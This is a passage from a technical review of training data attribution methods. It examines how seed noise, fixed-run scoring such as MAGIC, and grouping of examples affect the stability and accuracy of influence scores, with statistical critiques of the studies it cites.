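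A high p-value does not mean that the effect is zero. With 50 independent models on each side, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.56 standard deviations and would usually miss much smaller effects. But five checkpoints from the same run are very similar, so 50 checkpoints from ten runs are closer to ten independent models than to 50. With ten on each side, the detectable effect rises to about 1.25 standard deviations.

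The test also wrongly treats its differences as independent. It compares each of the 50 models trained with the image to each of the 50 trained without it, which gives 2,500 differences that share models. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between models, the difference between two averages of $T$ independent models has variance $2\sigma^2/T$, but the test uses $2\sigma^2/T^2$. For 50 models, this makes the standard error about seven times too small and the p-values too low.

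Yet several of the average p-values are too high. If no image had any effect and the test were exact, the average would be 0.5, and real effects would only lower it. Averages of 0.692 and 0.786 therefore indicate that the test produces p-values that are too large, probably because the runs with and without an image started from the same parameters. Variation common to both runs cancels in the average difference, but the test's variance formula still counts it.

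The pairs aren't independent evidence either. Vary and colleagues point out that each training run is used for every query, so its noise is correlated across queries. The 135,000 digit pairs come from about 1,510 training runs, and all of them use the same ten runs on the full dataset. A few unusual runs could shift a large share of the p-values together, which may be why the averages fluctuate so much as the dataset grows.

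These problems make the mean p-values a poor measure of the size of the noise. K and Søgaard's direct comparison of seeds is better evidence for the broader conclusion that a handful of runs can't measure most single-example effects. Both experiments used very small datasets, where one image is a much larger share of the training data than one document is of a web corpus. All else being equal, the effect of one example should be even smaller in a large corpus, though a rare fact that appears in only one document could be an exception.

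### Further training from one finished model

Retraining from scratch is not the only way to leave out an example. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has downloaded a finished model and can't repeat its training. They propose training that model a little further, once on the full dataset and once without the example, and comparing the losses on the query. Their target is the average difference over random data orders:

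$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[L(q;\,\theta_{-i}^{\xi}) - L(q;\,\theta_{\text{full}}^{\xi})\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is the data order, and both sets of parameters start from the same finished model, which removes variation in initialisation. The comparison therefore measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, rather than what the example contributed during training.

Wei and colleagues averaged the effect of leaving out a training example over 100 seeds, using four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and film-review phrases labelled by sentiment. They left out 100 examples one at a time for each tabular dataset, and 50 for the images and the text. The text experiment took about 1,000 GPU-hours. They compared the measured effects with scores from gradient-based methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

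Averaging the measured effects over more seeds increased agreement on all six datasets, with most of the gain in the first 10 or 20 seeds. Random noise would produce a curve of this shape. A method that predicted the average effects perfectly would have an expected correlation of about $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/K}$ with effects measured over $K$ seeds, where $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. If $\lambda$ is 10, this gives 0.30 for one seed, 0.71 for 10, 0.82 for 20 and 0.95 for 100. If $\lambda$ is 100, agreement would still be rising steeply after 20 seeds. The noise in further training therefore seems moderate, at least for the examples with the largest effects, which dominate cosine similarity.

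The scores still agreed poorly with the measured effects on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews after averaging over 100 seeds, so noise in the measured effects probably isn't the main remaining problem for those two datasets. Almost all the measured effects in the film-review data were near zero, with one or two clear exceptions at either end of the range. The same two phrases were the most influential for almost every query, which suggests that they affected the classifier in general rather than particular predictions.

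Wei and colleagues measured the effects of retraining from scratch on two of the tabular datasets, and the gradient-based scores had almost no correlation with those effects. One explanation is that retraining from scratch differs from adjusting a trained model, as Bae and colleagues showed. Another is that the retraining effects were too noisy for any method to predict.

### How many seeds are enough?

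Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy." They trained small networks on one of the same two tables, which contains measurements of concrete strength. To predict the effect of removing an example, they used unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how the final parameters would change if the example had slightly less weight.

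The correlation between the predictions and the outputs of individual retrained models was close to zero. Averaging both over seeds raised the correlation towards 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds. The models trained with and without each example had independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on noise cancelling between matched runs.

This is the best evidence that single-example effects are real and predictable, and it answers K and Søgaard's objection in at least one case. But it comes from a single query on a small tabular dataset. It also doesn't show that the methods Wei and colleagues tested work, because those methods used one finished model, whereas unrolled differentiation uses the whole training run. A fair comparison would test both kinds of method on averages over the same hundreds of retrained models.

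Matching the seeds could reduce the number of runs. If the outputs of two runs with the same seed have correlation $r$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, so a correlation of 0.9 would cut the required runs by a factor of ten. The retraining experiment in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, follows this approach on a comparatively small training corpus. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each lacked one example, a total of 2,550 runs. All the models for a given seed had the same initial parameters and batches, except that the batch with the missing example had seven examples instead of eight. The researchers chose the 50 examples at random before computing any scores, so the results describe ordinary examples as well as highly ranked ones.

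Matching helps only if the two runs stay similar until the end. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pre-training a language model with and without a single injected example. The correlation within seeds was near zero, so matching removed essentially none of the variance. The experiment found a large effect on the injected text after fifty steps but detected none at the end of training. The final effect may not have been zero, and the experiment used only one pair of texts. Still, it shows that the result can depend heavily on when the effect is measured, and most attribution methods for finished models measure it at the end.

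### Explaining the whole distribution of outputs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't regard seed variation only as something to average away. A training set determines a whole distribution of possible models, and they propose predicting how that distribution changes when an example is missing. Let $P$ be the distribution of the query's output over training runs on the full data, and $P_{-i}$ the distribution without example $i$. They define distributional influence as

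$$\Delta(P, P_{-i})$$

where $\Delta$ can be any measure of difference. If it is the difference between the two means, the result is the ordinary leave-one-out effect. It can also be the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outputs in one distribution to reproduce the other. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) accordingly describes this approach as making training randomness part of what attribution explains.

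The choice can change which documents matter. Suppose the tides answer has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. Removing document A lowers the average log-probability by 0.03 and leaves the spread alone. Removing document B leaves the average alone but raises the standard deviation to 0.15. For two bell curves, the Wasserstein distance is

$$\sqrt{(\text{difference in means})^2 + (\text{difference in standard deviations})^2}$$

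so it is 0.03 for A and 0.05 for B. An ordinary leave-one-out effect would rank A first and give B a score of zero, even though B is what keeps the model's answers consistent from one training run to the next.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a synthetic regression task, where removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary sharply between runs. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed this. These results are hard to reconcile with Panda and colleagues' view that $\mu$ alone is enough for ordinary neural network training, because $\mu$ doesn't capture changes in spread.

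The measures also ranked random subsets of the training data differently. On the concrete data, the most influential tenth by change in mean shared 47% of its members with the most influential tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% with the most influential tenth by change in variance. For handwritten digits, the figures were 54% and 11%. Chance would produce an overlap of about 10%. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because there were only 20 subsets to rank and 50 models for each. A standard deviation estimated from 50 runs has a typical error of about 10%, and an estimated Wasserstein distance is above zero even when the two distributions are identical.

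Changing the target doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to measure the effect of a single example. Detecting a 1% change in the standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 78,000 runs with the example and as many without it, assuming the outputs follow a bell curve. Panda and colleagues also note that estimating $\mu$ directly would mean retraining hundreds of times with and without the data, and they instead estimate it from the gradients of a single training run.

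## Repeating the attribution over seeds: examples compared with groups

Measuring every example's effect by retraining takes far too many runs, but repeating the attribution takes much less compute. An engineer can train a handful of models on the same corpus with different seeds, score every example with each model, and correlate the rankings. The engineer can then add up the same scores by group to check whether group scores are more stable than single-example scores.

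### Synthetic tasks and the mechanisms that generated them

Bouadi and colleagues made this comparison with their tabular model and its 5,000 synthetic tasks, each a small artificial dataset. The program that generated the tasks recorded the structural mechanism behind each one's data and whether it had added missing values, confounding, a misleading shortcut, or a shift between the examples shown and the examples to predict. Each recorded property defines a group, and one task can belong to several. Every training run used the same tasks, and the default query was average performance on 22 real datasets.

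The researchers computed scores under different seeds and checkpoints, rescaled them within each run, and effectively scored each mechanism as the mean of its tasks. They then averaged the rank correlations between pairs of variants, first for tasks and then for mechanisms. The last two columns below are calculated from their results by treating these correlations as reliabilities.

| Method | Stability of tasks | Stability of mechanisms | Fall in noise-to-signal ratio | Expected stability of tasks after averaging two runs |
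|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 44% | 0.92 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 24% | 0.89 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 32% | 0.88 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 9% | 0.82 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.82 for tasks and 0.86 for mechanisms, which match none of the four methods.)

Grouping helped every method, but not by much. Suppose a mechanism covers 500 tasks and accounts for just 1% of the variance in their true effects. If the errors were independent, the noise-to-signal ratio would fall by 83%, and the stability of influence functions would rise from 0.85 to 0.97. The ratio actually fell by 44%. One explanation is that a new seed shifts the scores of many tasks with the same mechanism together. Another is that the mechanisms hardly differ in their true effects, so averaging removes nearly as much signal as noise. The second explanation has some support,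 because the scores were only weakly related to the mechanisms. When the query was a behaviour linked to a particular mechanism, a random task with that mechanism outscored a random task without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The mechanism figures are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.85 over 5,000 independent items has a 95% margin of error of less than 0.01. With ten items, a correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.98, and with twenty items from about 0.78 to 0.96. Averaging over several pairs of runs narrows these ranges, but overlapping mechanisms widen them because one task's noise enters several group scores. Bouadi and colleagues don't report the number of mechanisms or runs, or error bars for stability. The improvement appears for all four methods, which makes it more believable, though the methods may share trained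 models.

All these figures could also overstate stability across seeds, because some of the comparisons are between checkpoints from the same run. These checkpoints share an initialisation and much of their training history, so their scores should agree better than scores from separate runs.

### Does stability go with causal effect?

Bouadi and colleagues also removed highly ranked tasks and retrained from scratch with the same number of updates. When they removed the top 5% according to influence functions, the average area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four subsets, and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003.

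All four methods were compared by removing the tenth of tasks that each ranked highest. The comparison was then repeated among tasks containing a shortcut, measuring how the model coped with shortcuts. The table shows how much more performance fell than it did after random removal. It also shows shortcut enrichment, which is the proportion of shortcut tasks in the top 5% divided by their proportion in the whole corpus, so 1 means they were equally common in both.

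| Method | Stability of tasks | Extra fall, all tasks | Extra fall, shortcut tasks | Shortcut enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 1.60 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.81 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.10 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00 |

The four methods rank in the same order on stability and removal, but TRAK is nearly as stable as influence functions, while its extra fall across all tasks is only an eighth as large and well within the variation between random removals. The order is different for enrichment, where TracIn ranks first. TracIn was better at finding tasks that contained shortcuts, but influence functions were better at finding those whose removal mattered.

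These removals test task scores, because the researchers chose what to remove by ranking individual tasks. Testing the mechanism scores would mean removing all the tasks with one mechanism at a time and comparing the effects with the scores. The experiment therefore supports a small gain in stability from grouping but doesn't show whether grouping also improves accuracy.

### Attribution for one fixed run

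Low stability doesn't always mean that scores are wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the error of an attribution method into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

Here $w$ gives each training example a weight, 1 if included and 0 if removed. $f(w)$ is the output of a model trained with those weights, and $\hat f(w)$ is the method's prediction. The last term is seed noise. Ilyas and Engstrom make it zero by fixing the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice. They then ask what this particular run would have produced without the example, instead of what new runs would produce on average.

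MAGIC treats training as a chain of updates and calculates the exact derivative of the final model's output on a query with respect to each training example's weight. It starts from the finished model and moves backwards one update at a time, tracking how a small change in the parameters at that point would have altered the output. At each update, it calculates how much the weight of each example in the batch affected the output, then adds up each example's contributions over the run. If the total for example $i$ is $\beta_i$, the predicted change in the output from removing a set $R$ is $-\sum_{i\in R}\beta_i$.

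MAGIC's predictions for a fixed run can be very accurate. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. In *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method on a fine-tuned language model. MAGIC scored 0.983 over 400 retrained models, while three cheaper methods scored between 0.18 and 0.39.

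The score of example $i$ in run $a$ is $t_i + u_i^{(a)}$, where $t_i$ is the example's average effect and $u_i^{(a)}$ is the part specific to that run. Both parts are signal in a test that keeps the seed fixed, but only $t_i$ is signal in a correlation between runs. A method can therefore predict every run almost perfectly and still produce rankings that correlate weakly between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds gives accurate predictions for the average model, but that accurate predictions for the average model may be of little use for predicting any one run.

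### Wikipedia edits across five data orders

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used MAGIC to study a volunteer group that adds sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model on 236 passages, half from the group's edits and half chosen at random from other Wikipedia articles. They used one set of 80 queries about animal welfare and another of 90 general queries about the same companies and people. For each set of queries, they repeated training and scoring with five data orders.

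For the animal welfare queries, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers' edits in every run. For the general queries, four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would produce. The ranks of individual passages varied more. One passage about a restaurant company's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and four other passages were in the top ten in three runs. Brazilek and colleagues therefore trust an individual passage's rank only when it recurs in a substantial fraction of the seeds.

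The individual ranks weren't pure noise, though. At least five passages appeared in the top ten three or more times, whereas fewer than one would have on average if each run had drawn its top ten at random from the 118 edits.

The group result is very stable, but the comparison was easy. There were only two groups, and the queries were about the subject of one of them, so the result doesn't show that MAGIC could consistently rank fifty editors or websites. Other writing about animal welfare might have scored just as well. Brazilek and colleagues made a closer comparison using 72 sections, pairing each section on animal welfare with one on another subject from the same article. They used a larger model and scored the sections with TrackStar, a method based on gradient similarity that needs less compute. Animal welfare sections filled 68% of the top five places for animal welfare queries and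 52% for general ones. They didn't repeat this test over seeds.

Brazilek and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 1.00 for each of the ten MAGIC runs. They computed it within each run by removing five subsets of the passages and comparing predicted with actual effects, so it isn't a correlation between seeds. The quoted p-value, below $10^{-23}$, is impossible for five points, since a random ranking of five has a 1 in 120 chance of being perfect. The usual formula doesn't work at a correlation of 1, where a tiny rounding error can produce a p-value of about $10^{-24}$. Ten perfect rankings out of ten are still good evidence that the scores predicted the effects within each run.

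As a separate check, they fine-tuned one model on each half of the passages. The model trained on the volunteers' edits had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, compared with 12.4 for the other model (lower is better). The abstract describes this text as held out, but the methods section describes testing both models on the two sets of passages used for training. A model usually improves on text it has just trained on, so the lower perplexity is weak evidence for the attribution scores.

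### When group patterns repeat but example ranks don't

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, give a sharper example of scores that are accurate within a run but do not agree between runs. They trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures written in words, and traces of computer code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, but the test problems required adding and then multiplying. The researchers used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens over short stretches of training called windows.

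In four windows of 100 steps on the larger model, the median rank correlation with retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99. But on the smaller model, block rankings from different training seeds had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.08. Changing the batch size, optimiser or a damping setting while keeping the same blocks gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The most influential 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Rankings for different test problems in the same run agreed better, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.42.

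If the correlation between runs is 0.04, only about 4% of the variance in the scores reflects average effects. Even a ranking that predicted one run perfectly would then have a correlation of about 0.2 with the true average effects. This is consistent with K and Søgaard's finding that leave-one-out effects hardly correlate between seeds.

The family patterns were much more consistent. In the larger model, worked examples and isolated facts were usually two to three times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the whole window, and they were equally common among the most harmful 5%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as high sensitivity in both directions, and report that the families' mean scores were small and changed sign between windows. Some of these sign changes may be real, since the windows came from different stages of training. The spread of a family's scores is repeatable,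 but this result doesn't show that their mean or sum is stable.

A family can be over-represented at both extremes even if its average effect is zero. Suppose every block's score is random and centred on zero, but the scores in one half of the blocks have twice the spread of those in the other. Blocks from the half with the wider spread would be about 1.9 times as common in each extreme 5% as in the whole set. This pattern would reappear with every seed, even if each block's rank changed completely.

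Lee and colleagues also removed whole families and continued training with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. Removing isolated facts reduced the average to 126. The mean scores did not indicate such a large effect for worked examples. One reason may be that the scores covered 100 steps, while the removal experiment covered eight passes through the data. Worked examples were also the only family written in the same format as the test, so removing them may have left the model unable to use that format. The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order by removal effect as by over-representation among the most helpful blocks, though a perfect match between four items has a 1 in 24 probability by chance.

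### Errors that remain when the seed is fixed

Fixing the seed removes one source of error but leaves the approximations. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow a training run step by step. Their ground truth comes from repeating a run with one example missing from one update and everything else unchanged. The standard estimate of the resulting change in the query's loss is

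$$\eta_{s}\,\nabla \ell(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla \ell(z;\theta_{s})$$

where $z$ is the example, $q$ the query, $s$ the step at which the model used the example, $T$ the total number of steps, $\eta_t$ the learning rate and $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$. Leaving out the example changes the parameters by an amount proportional to its gradient. The product in brackets then carries that change through the remaining steps, treating each step as linear.

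The largest avoidable error came from using a formula for the wrong optimiser. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. On GPT-2, the rank correlation with retraining was between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on the learning rate, and a formula for AdamW raised it to between 0.73 and 0.84. On a larger model, Llama 3.2, the best correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67. This error is systematic, so averaging over seeds may not remove it.

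Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of later steps. When Deng and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold for a small image classifier, the rank correlation with retraining fell from 0.79 to 0.09. Tiny differences in how graphics processors calculate added relatively little error.

The results on arithmetic follow the same pattern. For the smaller model with a batch size of 256, Lee and colleagues measured correlations with retraining of 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. When they tried to score the whole training run, the calculation overflowed. Limiting its size prevented the overflow, but the scores then correlated with retraining at only 0.17 and 0.22 over 12 subsets, which is indistinguishable from chance. MAGIC's near-perfect results don't extend to every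 run, so each new setting needs its own check.

Errors that build up over later steps may also be a problem for group scores. Every example in a batch passes through the same later steps, and examples used early pass through more steps. If a group's examples are concentrated early in training, their errors may well be larger and more alike.

### More consistent scores for single examples

Methods other than grouping can also make scores more stable. Panda and colleagues proposed f-INE, which compares the gradients of training batches with the query's gradient many times during a run. It then estimates $\mu$ from how the distribution of results differs between batches that include an example and batches that don't.

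The f-INE paper tested consistency on handwritten digits by training with several seeds and comparing the sets of images that each method selected. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either. The conference poster gives averages of 0.564 for TracIn, 0.567 for influence functions, 0.736 for TRAK and 0.938 for f-INE. If the sets are the same size, two runs share about 72%, 72%, 85% and 97% of their selected images. How impressive these averages are depends on the size of the sets, since selecting half of all the images at random would give an average of about 0.33.

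More consistent methods didn't reliably perform better. When the researchers mislabelled 20% of the digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn at finding the mislabelled images, despite the large difference in consistency. TRAK was more consistent than TracIn but found fewer of the mislabelled images.

The results were better for a language model with eight billion parameters. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with biased answers about a politician to its fine-tuning data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted for language models. Over three seeds, the coefficient of variation was also 64% lower for f-INE's scores than for those of LESS. This coefficient is the standard deviation of an example's scores divided by the absolute value of their mean, averaged over all examples.

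Achieving the same reduction by averaging LESS scores would take about eight runs, but the comparison favors f-INE. If most scores were positive, adding 10 to every score would lower the coefficient of variation without changing any ranks. The last step of f-INE could have a similar effect, because it tries many thresholds and keeps the estimate furthest from zero. A rank correlation between seeds would have been more informative.

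### A stable group score with the wrong cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how a group score can be stable because of something other than the behaviour under study. The experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to answer one nonsense word with another. For the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some of the responses containing the target word received a bonus reward. The attribution methods then had to find these responses among all those the model produced in training.

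When Nautiyal gave all the responses from one training step a shared score, the results were similar across three seeds. Of the responses chosen by a variant of TracIn, 38% to 42% had received the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any information about the nonsense word, gave 39% to 42%. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns only when their rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so the steps where it was active tended to have large gradients. Among the early steps in which the model was learning, no method did noticeably better than chance.

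Scores for single responses were less stable than scores for whole steps. Nautiyal measured how often a response containing the target word outscored another response to the same prompt without it, after adjusting for how fluent the responses were. The figures for the three seeds were 49%, 62% and 63%, where 50% is chance. When the second model generated a new set of responses, its figure fell from 62% to 53%. The scores for whole steps were more stable mostly because they reflected gradient size, which is just as repeatable from seed to seed.

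Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem with a simpler method that multiplies the gradients of a block and a query at a single checkpoint. Its scores for individual blocks had almost no correlation with the results of retraining, even though it ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks sensible for a test of arithmetic.

### Averaging over runs or over examples

For the synthetic tasks, averaging over two runs should improve stability more than grouping by mechanism. Averaging would raise the stability of influence functions to about 0.92 and keep all 5,000 scores, whereas grouping raised it to 0.91 and left only one score per mechanism. The difference is larger for the other three methods. This estimate assumes the two runs have independent noise, so averaging two checkpoints from the same run would help less.

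Averaging over runs is much less practical for the arithmetic blocks. With a correlation of 0.04 between single runs, reaching a stability of 0.8 would take about 96 runs. Even at 0.08, the top of the range, it would take 46. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs a separate calculation for each query. Grouping would take far less compute, but the four families would be useful groups only if their mean effects differed consistently.

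Averaging scores over training runs suits someone choosing documents for the next run, but it removes the effects specific to one deployed model. Adding up scores by site within that model's own training run keeps those effects. An investigator could check a site's total by repeating the run with the same seed but without the site, provided the developer had kept the initial parameters and the data order.

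## Removing whole groups and retraining

Retraining without a website measures the site's effect directly, so its group score can be checked against the result. In 2019, Koh and colleagues made thousands of these comparisons using logistic regression. Their version has only one best set of parameters for a given training set, and retraining reaches it with any seed. There is therefore no seed noise, and one retrained model per group is enough.

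### Coherent groups in logistic regression

The main experiment covered five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, Koh and colleagues built about 1,700 groups, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They formed the groups in seven ways:

- examples with similar values of one feature
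- clusters of examples with similar features overall
- clusters of examples with similar gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset
- examples with large positive scores for a chosen test example
- examples with large negative scores for a chosen test example

Most of these groups are meant to be hard cases for influence functions, which assume small changes to the model. Removing a random tenth of the data changes a model little, because the remaining examples are much like the missing ones, but removing a tenth that all have something in common can change it a lot.

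The predicted effect of a group was usually the sum of its members' influence scores. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the predicted magnitudes were often badly wrong. Predictions usually had the right sign but were too small. This pattern did not hold for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example.

Two features of the design probably made the groups easier to rank. First, their sizes varied a hundredfold, and larger groups tend to have larger effects. Koh and colleagues limited this problem by including small groups with both high and low average scores. Second, about 1,200 of the 1,700 groups consisted of examples with extreme scores for one of six test examples, which widens the range of effects. Fifty websites of similar size would be harder to rank.

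### How a ranking can survive large errors

The underestimates have a simple cause. Influence functions work out how far the parameters would move against the resistance of the full training data, which the Hessian $H$ describes. But removing a group also removes its own contribution to that resistance, $H_G$. If $g_G$ is the sum of the group's gradients and $f$ is the measured output, the two estimates are

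$$\text{influence} = \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} g_G \qquad\qquad \text{Newton} = \nabla f^{\top} (H - H_G)^{-1} g_G$$

The second formula, the one-step Newton approximation, came close to the retrained results on most of the datasets, so the outdated Hessian accounts for most of the error. The Newton formula takes much more computing because every group needs its own matrix inverse.

If four groups each affect a different parameter, the Newton estimate for each group is its influence estimate divided by $1-s$, where $s$ is the group's share of the loss curvature for that parameter. The table shows two cases with the same predictions.

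| Group | Predicted effect | Share, case 1 | Actual effect, case 1 | Share, case 2 | Actual effect, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

In case 1, every prediction is half the true value, so the rank correlation is 1. In case 2, the predictions are closer to the truth on average, with a mean error of 1.8 instead of 2.5, but the rank correlation is −0.4. The accuracy of the ranking depends on whether the underestimate is consistent across groups.

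Group A in case 2 resembles the forty duplicate pages about tides. The group itself provides most of the resistance, so the effect of removing it is much larger than the sum of its examples' individual scores.

Koh and colleagues proved that good rankings aren't guaranteed. If a group consists of copies of one example, the Newton estimate for a test prediction lies between the influence estimate and that estimate multiplied by

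$$1 + \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the unregularised Hessian and $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation, which keeps the parameters small. With weak regularisation, the upper limit is so high that almost any order is possible. They built a dataset with only four distinct points in which a low predicted effect could go with a high Newton estimate.

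Groups of different examples have no such limits, because removing them can also change the direction in which the parameters move. In a synthetic dataset of 120 points, Koh and colleagues chose pairs of points and a test example for which the two estimates were almost uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. They searched for this failure, so the result doesn't show that such cases are common. They also used weak regularisation on real datasets, yet predicted and actual effects followed each other closely there, and they couldn't explain why.

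### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also tested two sets of naturally occurring groups. In the first set, each group consisted of the sentences about chemicals and diseases that one of 28 automatic rules had labelled. The predicted and actual effects of removing these groups had a rank correlation of 1.

This was probably an easy test. Each rule gave only positive labels or only negative ones, so removing it changed the balance between the classes. The size of the effect depended strongly on how many sentences the rule labelled, but not on how often its labels were correct. Counting the sentences each rule labelled might have been enough to rank the rules well.

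The second set consisted of 380 crowdworkers who had written sentence pairs for a dataset of about 393,000 examples. The task was to decide whether two sentences agreed, contradicted each other or did neither. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their effect, but the rank correlation with retraining was still between 0.77 and 0.86. This result is more relevant for scoring websites or data suppliers than the higher correlations for the constructed groups. However, the classifier was simple and only 50.4% accurate, and Koh and colleagues left open whether neural networks would give similar results.

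### Clusters of examples with similar gradients

Ley and colleagues tested groups of training examples on neural networks, including an image classifier and the language model BERT. Their best groups came from clustering examples by the gradient of the loss at the model's last layer before classification. Examples in the same cluster push the model's output in similar directions.

The researchers removed the highest-scoring groups until 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data was gone, then retrained and measured accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means the scores were better at finding important data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell about as much with single examples as with groups of 4, 16 and 64, while grouping took far less computing. To compare grouping methods on handwritten digits, they retrained ten times with different seeds.

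Grouping therefore lost little accuracy, but it didn't improve the scores either. An improvement was unlikely for TracIn and standard influence functions, because each group score is the sum of the members' scores. Random groups, which mixed positive and negative scores, did worse than gradient clusters. In the most important gradient cluster of 64, every example had a positive score.

This experiment also tests only the top of the ranking, and only as a block. Removing a fifth of the 60,000 digits in groups of 64 takes out about 188 groups together. The result can't show whether the tenth group matters more than the hundredth. (The removals of synthetic tasks by Bouadi and colleagues have the same limitation.)

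### Do groups do better at pruning?

Grouping appears to help much more when the aim is to discard unimportant data. When Ley and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 25%, 50% or 75% of the training set and retrained, group scores significantly outperformed single-example scores. The table gives test accuracy after removing 75%, with groups of 256 for the credit applications and 1,024 for the other datasets. "Fisher" is a version of influence functions that replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from the training gradients.

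| Dataset | Method | Single examples | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications, two classes | TracIn | 47.9% | 71.6% |
| Credit applications, two classes | Fisher | 42.5% | 72.6% |
| Questions and answers, two classes | TracIn | 46.4% | 83.3% |
| Questions and answers, two classes | Fisher | 75.2% | 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits | TracIn | 85.8% | 96.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Fisher | 95.6% | 95.9% |
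| CIFAR-10 photographs | TracIn | 74.4% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fisher | 86.9% | 87.6% |

Three of the single-example results are below 50% on a two-class task, which is worse than chance. Noisy scores can't explain this. If the scores were pure noise, pruning would leave a random quarter of the data (nearly 2,000 credit applications or 12,500 question-and-answer pairs), and a model trained on that should do much better than chance.

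In the credit results, three different models scored exactly 47.9% accuracy, with almost no variation between runs, and another pruned model scored 52.1%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the three models put every applicant in one class and the fourth put every applicant in the other. Keeping only the highest-scoring examples may have left too little variety to learn from. The model that scored 42.5% did worse than all four, so it seems to have learned a relationship that was partly backwards.

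Ley and colleagues compare only single examples with groups, though random pruning would also have been a useful comparison. The group results barely depend on the attribution method. Across three methods, accuracy after removing 75% of the data was 95.9% to 96.1% for the digits and 87.5% to 87.6% for the photographs. With single examples, it ranged from 85.8% to 95.6% for the digits and from 74.4% to 86.9% for the photographs. Large groups may keep a varied sample of the data almost regardless of their scores. Grouping would then protect against a poor selection rule without making the scores more accurate.

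Grouping was less successful at finding mislabelled examples. Ley and colleagues flipped some training labels at random and checked the lowest-scoring data first. They measured success by the area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is chance. On the question-and-answer data, the Fisher variant scored 0.667 with single examples, 0.695 with the smallest groups and 0.508 with groups of 256. On CIFAR-10, however, TracIn improved slightly from 0.700 to 0.707 at size 256, and standard influence functions from 0.656 to 0.685.

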